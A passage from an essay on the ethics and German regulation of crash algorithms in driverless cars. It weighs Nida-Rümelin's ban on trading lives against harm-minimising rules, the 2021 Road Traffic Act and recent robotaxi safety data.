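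The ban on offsetting is Nida-Rümelin's principle of non-comparability almost word for word. That principle also permits general programming in the narrow sense, since nobody is harmed for the safety of others when a car slows down near a school. It doesn't permit a program that hits one cyclist to spare five, at least on the strict reading that applies the principle to people already in danger. He could therefore welcome the report without accepting everything the third part of rule 9 might allow. But his own position isn't entirely clear either, because he and Hevelke had argued that, before the accident, a rule that reduces deaths can be in everyone's interest.

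### What the 2021 Act requires

The federal government responded in August 2017 with a plan of action (Bundesregierung 2017). In it, the government summarised rule 9 more strictly than the Commission had written it, and treated programming cars to cause fewer injuries as defensible only within the bans on ranking people, offsetting victims and sacrificing uninvolved people. It also promised binding law on unavoidable accidents, with three principles: cars should avoid such situations as far as possible, put people before property, and never rank people by personal features. The government left the ban on offsetting out of this list.

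It is also missing from the Act on autonomous driving, which parliament passed in 2021. The government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move driverless vehicles from trials to regular operation. The Act added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. As enacted in 2021, its second paragraph requires an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

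- The system must serve to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weight them further by personal characteristics.

The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic, so the third condition does not forbid a car from counting them. An engineer could even argue that the duty to reduce harm requires it. A critic could answer that Article 1 takes precedence over any statute, and that the duty only means harming people as little as possible without trading one for another. The text does not clearly support either argument.

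In June 2022, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr set out technical requirements in a ministerial decree, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). As originally issued, before a law of May 2026 amended it, the decree also said that a car may not prioritize its passengers' protection over other people's. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule", because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would put their occupants first. The rule doesn't expressly forbid a car that always sacrifices its passengers. An EU regulation of August 2022 has similar rules on personal characteristics and on passengers, and it doesn't settle whether numbers count either.

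The table compares these rules with Nida-Rümelin's principle on its strict reading.

| What the car does | Principle of non-comparability | Rule 9 (2017) | Section 1e (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down early near a school | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Spares a child rather than an old man because of age | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Swerves from five people on the road into one on the pavement | forbidden | forbidden, if the pedestrian counts as uninvolved | not settled |
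| Hits one person rather than five when all are already in danger | forbidden | the Commission did not agree | not settled |

Accident statistics complicate even the ban on personal characteristics. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites research that found a driver aged 70 is three times as likely to die in a crash between two cars as a driver aged 20. A car that minimises expected deaths would therefore tend to steer towards the younger person, because age affects the probability of death even if nobody has assigned the two lives different values. If engineers remove age from the calculation, the car underestimates the danger to older people. Von Ungern-Sternberg would allow cars to use such statistics to predict injuries but not to rank lives, although a car that follows this rule may still steer towards the younger driver.

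### Whether the judgment applies to crash algorithms

Von Ungern-Sternberg says that counting and weighing victims is taboo in the German debate, but she argues that the taboo should not extend to crash algorithms. The law already determines in advance who bears a risk of death. It sets which patient receives a donor organ first, and it has long allowed road traffic even though traffic kills people. The Aviation Security Act authorised the state to take lives directly, whereas a crash algorithm, in her view, distributes the risks of driving so as to protect as many lives as possible. She argues that it also respects the equal right to life, because people are in the smaller group by chance, not because anyone values them less.

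A crash algorithm can't be distinguished from the Aviation Security Act just because nobody knows the victims when the rule is made, though both she and the Commission put weight on the rule coming before the accident. Parliament also passed section 14(3) of the Act before any hijacking it would apply to, when nobody knew who would be on board. The court heard the case because the complainants flew often and might one day be among the victims. Allowing hijacked planes to be shot down might even have lowered everyone's overall risk, since people who fly also spend time in buildings, but the judges still struck the section down.

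Probability makes a larger difference. Shooting down an airliner kills nearly everyone on board. In one of von Ungern-Sternberg's examples, swerving onto the pavement gives a pedestrian a 55% chance of dying, and many manoeuvres carry far lower risks. In *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use gas against hostage-takers in a Moscow theatre, although it also endangered the hostages, partly because they had a real chance of surviving. However, the gas was meant to save those same hostages, while swerving does not benefit the pedestrian. The difference in probability is also only one of degree, and it disappears if the car is almost certain to kill her.

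A better reason to distinguish the cases is that the car will kill somebody whatever it does. If the state doesn't shoot down the plane, the hijackers kill the people on the ground, and the state has failed to protect them. In Foot's terms, the state's negative duty not to kill conflicts with its positive duty to help, and the court gave priority to the negative duty. But the makers of a car whose brakes have failed, like Foot's tram driver, face a conflict between two negative duties, and the judgment doesn't settle which should take priority.

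This distinction doesn't cover every crash. If a lorry is about to hit five people and a self-driving car could push it onto a pavement where one person is walking, the car is in a position much closer to the air force's. The judgment gives Nida-Rümelin strong support in such a case, but much less where the car itself is the danger and everyone within its reach is already at risk.

Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks the constitution leaves parliament several options for such cases. Cars could choose at random, decide by the number of people at risk, or put the risk on someone who has broken the traffic rules. They could also stay on the road whatever happens, as a train stays on its rails, so that people on the pavement would know they are safe. She wants parliament to choose, because manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour their own passengers. Nida-Rümelin also treats programming a sacrifice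 as a public question. The 2021 Act left the question of numbers open, which gave manufacturers room to answer it themselves.

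## Risk before the accident, fairness and the case for driverless cars

The makers of a driverless car can also defend its programming ex ante, by the risks each person faces before any accident, rather than by who is harmed. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin defend the introduction of driverless cars this way. If their defence also covers a car that hits one person to spare five, it supports a rule that Nida-Rümelin rejects.

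### Safer cars and their new victims

In 2013 the American philosopher Patrick Lin raised a doubt about the lives that safer cars would save. If driverless cars halved the 32,000 deaths a year on US roads, they might do so by saving 20,000 people while contributing to the deaths of 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. The gain then looks like a trade of some lives for others.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin take this seriously because they agree that no benefit to others can justify violating a person's fundamental rights, but they argue that introducing driverless cars doesn't violate those rights. Whether a decision is in someone's interest depends on the chances at the time, whatever happens later. If flying from Egypt to South Africa is much safer than going by boat, a friend who recommends the plane gives good advice, even if the plane crashes and a colleague on the boat has a pleasant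 journey. Similarly, having a glued-in windscreen was in an accident victim's interest even if it delayed rescuers while the victim bled to death.

This reasoning uses expected value, but only within one person's life. Each person compares their own risk with and without the cars, and no one's gain has to make up for another's loss, so the separateness of persons is no obstacle. The reply assumes, however, that the cars don't raise the risk for any identifiable group. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin concede that if the cars did, this could be a major ethical problem.

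Much depends on how finely we divide people into groups. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think that even 5% fewer accidents would be a powerful reason to promote the cars. They cite a German average of one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres, so a car that is 5% safer would have one about every 1.54 million kilometres. A careful driver who has one every 3 million kilometres would nearly double his risk by switching. He could keep driving himself, and he would benefit when worse drivers switched, but a law that forced everyone to switch might leave him worse off.

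Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would limit manufacturers' liability so that development remains affordable, except where a company knowingly sells a dangerous car. They would require users to intervene only as long as users can really prevent accidents. Once users can't, they would spread the costs of accidents over all users through a tax or compulsory insurance, because a user whose car crashes is merely unlucky.

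### From safer cars to a harm-minimising rule

In a hypothetical town of N people, a car's brakes sometimes fail, so that it must hit either five people or one. Everyone is equally likely to be standing in any of the six places. If the car always hits the five, each resident's risk of being hit is 5/N per brake failure. Tossing a coin reduces this to 3/N, and a harm-minimising rule reduces it to 1/N. In a town of 100,000 people, the risk is 1 in 20,000 if the car always hits the five and 1 in 100,000 under the harm-minimising rule. Every resident therefore has a selfish reason to want the harm-minimising rule, and the argument doesn't require the claim that five lives are worth more than one.

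Now suppose the one person is always on the pavement and the five are always on the road. In this town, 20,000 people use only the pavement, and the other 80,000 use only the road.

| Risk per event | Car stays on the road | Car swerves onto the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Each road user | 5 in 80,000 | 0 |
| Each pavement user | 0 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average resident | 5 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

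The average risk falls as much as before, but the people on the pavement face a new danger. They are an identifiable group, so the ex ante defence fails under Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's own condition.

Real towns lie somewhere in between. If all residents spent a fifth of their time on the pavement, swerving would again reduce everyone's risk from 5/N to 1/N. But children, and adults who can't afford a car, walk far more than they travel by car, so the rule could raise their risk even if it lowers most people's.

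The economist John Harsanyi used the assumption of equal chances in the 1950s to derive a form of utilitarianism from self-interest. Someone who is equally likely to be any of N people, with welfare levels U₁ to U_N, has an expected welfare of (U₁ + … + U_N)/N. This equals the average welfare, so a selfish person in this position wants the average to be as high as possible. In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller used similar reasoning to defend a mandatory harm-minimising rule for cars. They argued that if buyers could choose their car's ethics, selfish buyers would choose to protect themselves, and others would follow to avoid being exploited. Everyone would then be less safe than under a common rule, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Nida-Rümelin can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion, because people know a good deal about whether they will be driving or walking.

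Even a rule that lowers everyone's risk equally can be wrong. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris described a "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs. If 200 people in a town of 100,000 die each year because they can't get an organ, and each donor saves two, the lottery kills 100 people and halves everyone's risk. Hardly anyone would accept it, and Nida-Rümelin can't, because he insists that doctors treat the injured motorcyclist.

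So he needs to explain why lower risks justify glued-in windscreens but not the lottery. Foot's distinction provides a reason, since the lottery kills people who were in no danger in order to help others. A car that swerves onto the pavement is like the lottery in this respect. But when a car will hit somebody whatever it does, the ex ante argument for counting numbers is quite strong. That argument also challenges the strict reading of the principle of non-comparability, which forbids counting even in such cases.

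In his German paper on trolley problems, Hevelke examines the rule that self-driving cars should minimise harm. He discusses the higher risks it creates for particular groups, and whether it uses its victims as a means, creates perverse incentives and is fair. Using victims as a means is the least common of these problems, because hitting someone usually does not help a swerving car avoid the original collision. But if a car with failed brakes rams an occupied car in order to stop before a crossing, it uses the people inside as a buffer.

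### Careless pedestrians

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld raise the problem of fairness in the ninth chapter of their book. In their example, six people walk into the street without looking, and a self-driving car can avoid them only by seriously injuring its occupant or a pedestrian on the pavement. A car programmed to minimise injuries would injure the one person instead of the six. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld object that its makers have programmed it to sacrifice an innocent person to protect the people who caused the accident.

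This case is persuasive, but it doesn't specifically support the principle of non-comparability. On a strict reading of that principle, the car may not sacrifice the pedestrian even if the six were crossing carefully at a green light. Their carelessness matters only to someone who would otherwise take the number of lives into account.

The Finnish philosopher Antti Kauppinen holds a view of that kind. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, he imagines three students who race each other home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't brake in time and can avoid them only by swerving onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to swerve. The students don't deserve to die, but they have lost their right not to bear this risk, because they chose to create it and could easily have avoided it. In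 a second case, three marathon runners follow a misleading sign onto an open road. They had no way of knowing about the danger, so their rights are intact, and the driver should swerve and endanger one person instead of three.

Some philosophers consider people's position instead of their fault. They distinguish people already involved in an impending crash from people who would be in danger only if the car changed course, and they let the car minimise harm only among the first group. This is similar to the Ethics Commission's ban on sacrificing people who take no part in creating the risks of traffic. The two approaches give different answers in the marathon case.

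| Who could be hit | Harm-minimising rule | Kauppinen | Protecting the uninvolved | Non-comparability, strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reckless students on the road, one person on the pavement | swerve | don't swerve | don't swerve | don't swerve |
| Three misdirected runners on the road, one person on the pavement | swerve | swerve | don't swerve | don't swerve |
| Three people or one, all blameless and already in danger | hit the one | hit the one | hit the one | don't decide by numbers |

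Kauppinen's approach would be hard to program. The car would have to distinguish a drunk student from a lost runner, or a reckless cyclist from one who hasn't noticed the car. He thinks people are fairly good at such judgments and that cars of the near future will not be. He therefore sees some reason to keep driverless cars away from places where they constantly meet people, though this has to be weighed against the accidents they would prevent. However, a driver with half a second to react is unlikely to use this ability. A car that never leaves the road would protect Sven without making such judgments, but it would also hit the marathon runners.

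Kauppinen also disagrees with Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin about passengers. Suppose Jerry's well-maintained car goes out of control and will either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or fall into a ravine with Jerry inside. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin say such a user is merely unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck frees Jerry from blame but not from bearing the risk, because he chose to use a car and Janey chose nothing dangerous. Kauppinen concludes that a programmer with no ties to either should by default direct more of the risk towards Jerry.

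The two positions are closer than they look, since Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would also make users pay for the risk they create. They would spread the financial cost over all users, but the physical harm from a fall into a ravine can't be shared that way. Kauppinen's argument is also weaker for a passenger who didn't choose the journey, such as a child.

### Well-protected cars and everyday risks

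The book's other objection concerns false incentives. If a car that cannot avoid a collision steers towards the best-protected vehicle, people have a reason to buy less safe ones. Say a collision kills the driver of a sturdy car 5% of the time and the driver of a flimsy one 20% of the time. An out-of-control car must hit one of two neighbours, and it tosses a coin if they are equally protected. Each driver's risk of death is then:

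| Your car | Neighbour's car is sturdy | Neighbour's car is flimsy |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdy | 2.5% | 5% |
| Flimsy | 0% | 10% |

If your neighbour's car is sturdy, you are safer in a flimsy one. With these numbers, a flimsy car is the better choice once more than two thirds of the other cars are sturdy. The real incentive to choose a flimsy car would be much weaker, because such choices between targets are rare and a sturdy car protects its driver in every other crash.

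A consequentialist can also accept this objection. If steering towards sturdy cars leads people to buy flimsy ones and more people die as a result, the rule doesn't have the best consequences, and the engineer should choose another. A consequentialist will find it harder to accept the complaint that people who paid for protection become the preferred targets. The rule raises their risk to lower other people's, which Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition was meant to rule out.

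Most of the risks that cars distribute are much smaller. A car overtaking a cyclist can leave more room, but only by driving closer to oncoming traffic. Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) addressed such cases in *Autonomous Driving Ethics: From Trolley Problem to Ethics of Risk* (2021). They proposed planning every manoeuvre with a formula that accounts for the total risk, the risk to the worst-off person and how equally the car treats people.

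These aims can conflict. Suppose passing close to the cyclist gives her an expected harm of 40 units and the passenger 5, while leaving more room gives each of them 25. A harm-minimising car would pass close because the total harm is lower, 45 against 50, but leaving more room is more equal and better for the worst-off person.

Any such formula compares one person's risk with another's, which a strict ban on offsetting would also forbid. But human drivers also distribute risk between themselves and a cyclist when they decide how much room to leave. Nida-Rümelin can't forbid this without forbidding traffic, so his principle needs a threshold below which people may impose risks on each other. Equal treatment and priority for the worst-off would at least fit his concern for individuals better than simply adding up everyone's risk.

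### Assistance systems and shared vehicles

Nida-Rümelin doesn't oppose automation in general. He told the Deutscher Ethikrat in 2017 that we should make every possible safety improvement through assistance systems and partly automated driving, for example on motorways, but that the driver should remain responsible in confusing situations until further notice. He and Weidenfeld go further in the book, saying that assistance systems can deliver all the safety benefits of digital technology in road traffic.

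Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also suggest combining self-driving technology with public transport. Small vehicles of the same size could dock together, carry one person after another and stay in use all day. Private driverless cars, by contrast, could double or quadruple traffic by dropping their owner at the office, driving home empty and coming back at lunchtime. They expect mixed traffic in cities for decades, since children will still run into the street and cyclists will still ignore the rules. For this reason, they think the state may not expropriate today's car owners across the board.

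At the 2017 meeting, the philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann challenged Nida-Rümelin about the lives this advice might fail to save. He asked whether we shouldn't accept 350 "algorithm deaths" a year if driverless cars prevented all 3,500 annual deaths on German roads, since 3,150 fewer people would die. Nida-Rümelin rejected the choice rather than giving the ex ante reply available in his paper. He pointed to airliners, which can take off and land by themselves but still have pilots because airlines think the option of handing over control makes flying safer.

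The comparison with pilots is not very convincing, because pilots are trained to take over and often have minutes to do so, while a driver may have a second or two. Nida-Rümelin acknowledged that the handover was the difficulty. He and Hevelke had doubted that an idle user could stay alert for an accident that might occur once in 2 million kilometres, and had recommended a duty to intervene only as an interim solution.

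Nida-Rümelin ended his talk by replying to a colleague who had said that people cause 90% of accidents and so should no longer drive. He suggested that we could all close our eyes at the wheel tomorrow and see what happens to the accident figures. He is right that the 90% figure doesn't show how many accidents a machine would cause in our place. There was little evidence on that in 2017, but there is much more now.

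### What the robotaxis have shown

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo, Google's sister company, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study summary from IIHS, an institute funded by US insurers, reports that these cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that they had 81% fewer injury crashes. According to CBT News, the study covered 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries in its own analysis of more than 220 million miles.

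The figures are limited because the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped beforehand, as Quartz (2026) noted. Fatal crashes are also too rare for firm conclusions. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, we would expect only about three deaths over the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven by June 2026.

More importantly for Nida-Rümelin's claim, Waymo compares its cars with the average human crash rate, which includes many drivers of old cars without modern assistance systems. Comparing them with drivers who have these systems would be fairer. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re came closer to this in 2024, when they compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with claims against recent human-driven cars, many of which had such systems. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than these recent cars and 92% fewer than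 human-driven cars overall. Today's assistance systems therefore probably don't provide all the safety gains of driverless cars, at least in the cities where Waymo operates.

Better driver-assistance systems might be as safe as a robotaxi. A manufacturer could put Waymo's sensors and software into an ordinary car and let them correct the driver's mistakes. But to match a robotaxi, the software would have to overrule the driver in almost every dangerous situation, and Nida-Rümelin wants the driver to stay responsible in those situations.

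The data also suggest that the cars make vulnerable road users safer, though they may not reduce crashes in every city. In September, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had reduced injury crashes by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. Axios reported 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but a slightly higher rate in Austin, where the sample was small. A city's residents are also an identifiable group, so if Austin's higher rate persisted, a lower national average would not answer Lin's objection.

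These figures measure how often crashes happen, so they are not evidence for a harm-minimising rule. A car can avoid most crashes by keeping its distance and braking early, without choosing between victims. Nida-Rümelin could therefore drop his claim about assistance systems and welcome robotaxis while still rejecting crash algorithms that weigh lives.

### Driverless cars on German roads

In 2017 Nida-Rümelin also made a legal argument for keeping the driver. He told the Deutscher Ethikrat that the Vienna Convention, a 1968 treaty on road traffic, required a driver to keep control of the vehicle at all times, and that Germany would have to withdraw from the treaty to allow driverless cars. This argument no longer holds, because an amendment in force since July 2022 counts an automated driving system as meeting the requirement for a driver if it complies with technical rules and the national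 law on its operation.

Germany had already permitted driverless vehicles in its 2021 Act. Kizilirmak (2026), in *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, explains that a commercial service needs approval for the vehicle and its operating area, registration for road use, and a licence to carry passengers. In September 2026 most German projects were still trials or pilots, while more than 8,000 robotaxis were operating commercially in over 20 cities, including in the United States and China. German law also requires a human supervisor who can shut down a driverless vehicle remotely. This keeps a person responsible, as Nida-Rümelin wanted, but a supervisor in a control room can hardly make the split-second decisions he wanted to leave to drivers.

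In August 2026 Waymo announced a service in Munich, where Nida-Rümelin taught for many years. Munich will be the company's first city in the European Union, according to Autohaus' *Fahrerlose Taxis in München*. Hesse (2026), in *Waymo bringt Robotaxis nach Deutschland*, reported that people would first drive the cars to map the streets, and that Waymo still needed regulatory approval. Waymo hopes to carry the public towards the end of 2027. The taxis would be shared vehicles that don't stand parked all day, which is part of what Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld proposed, but a private company would own them and write their crash algorithm.
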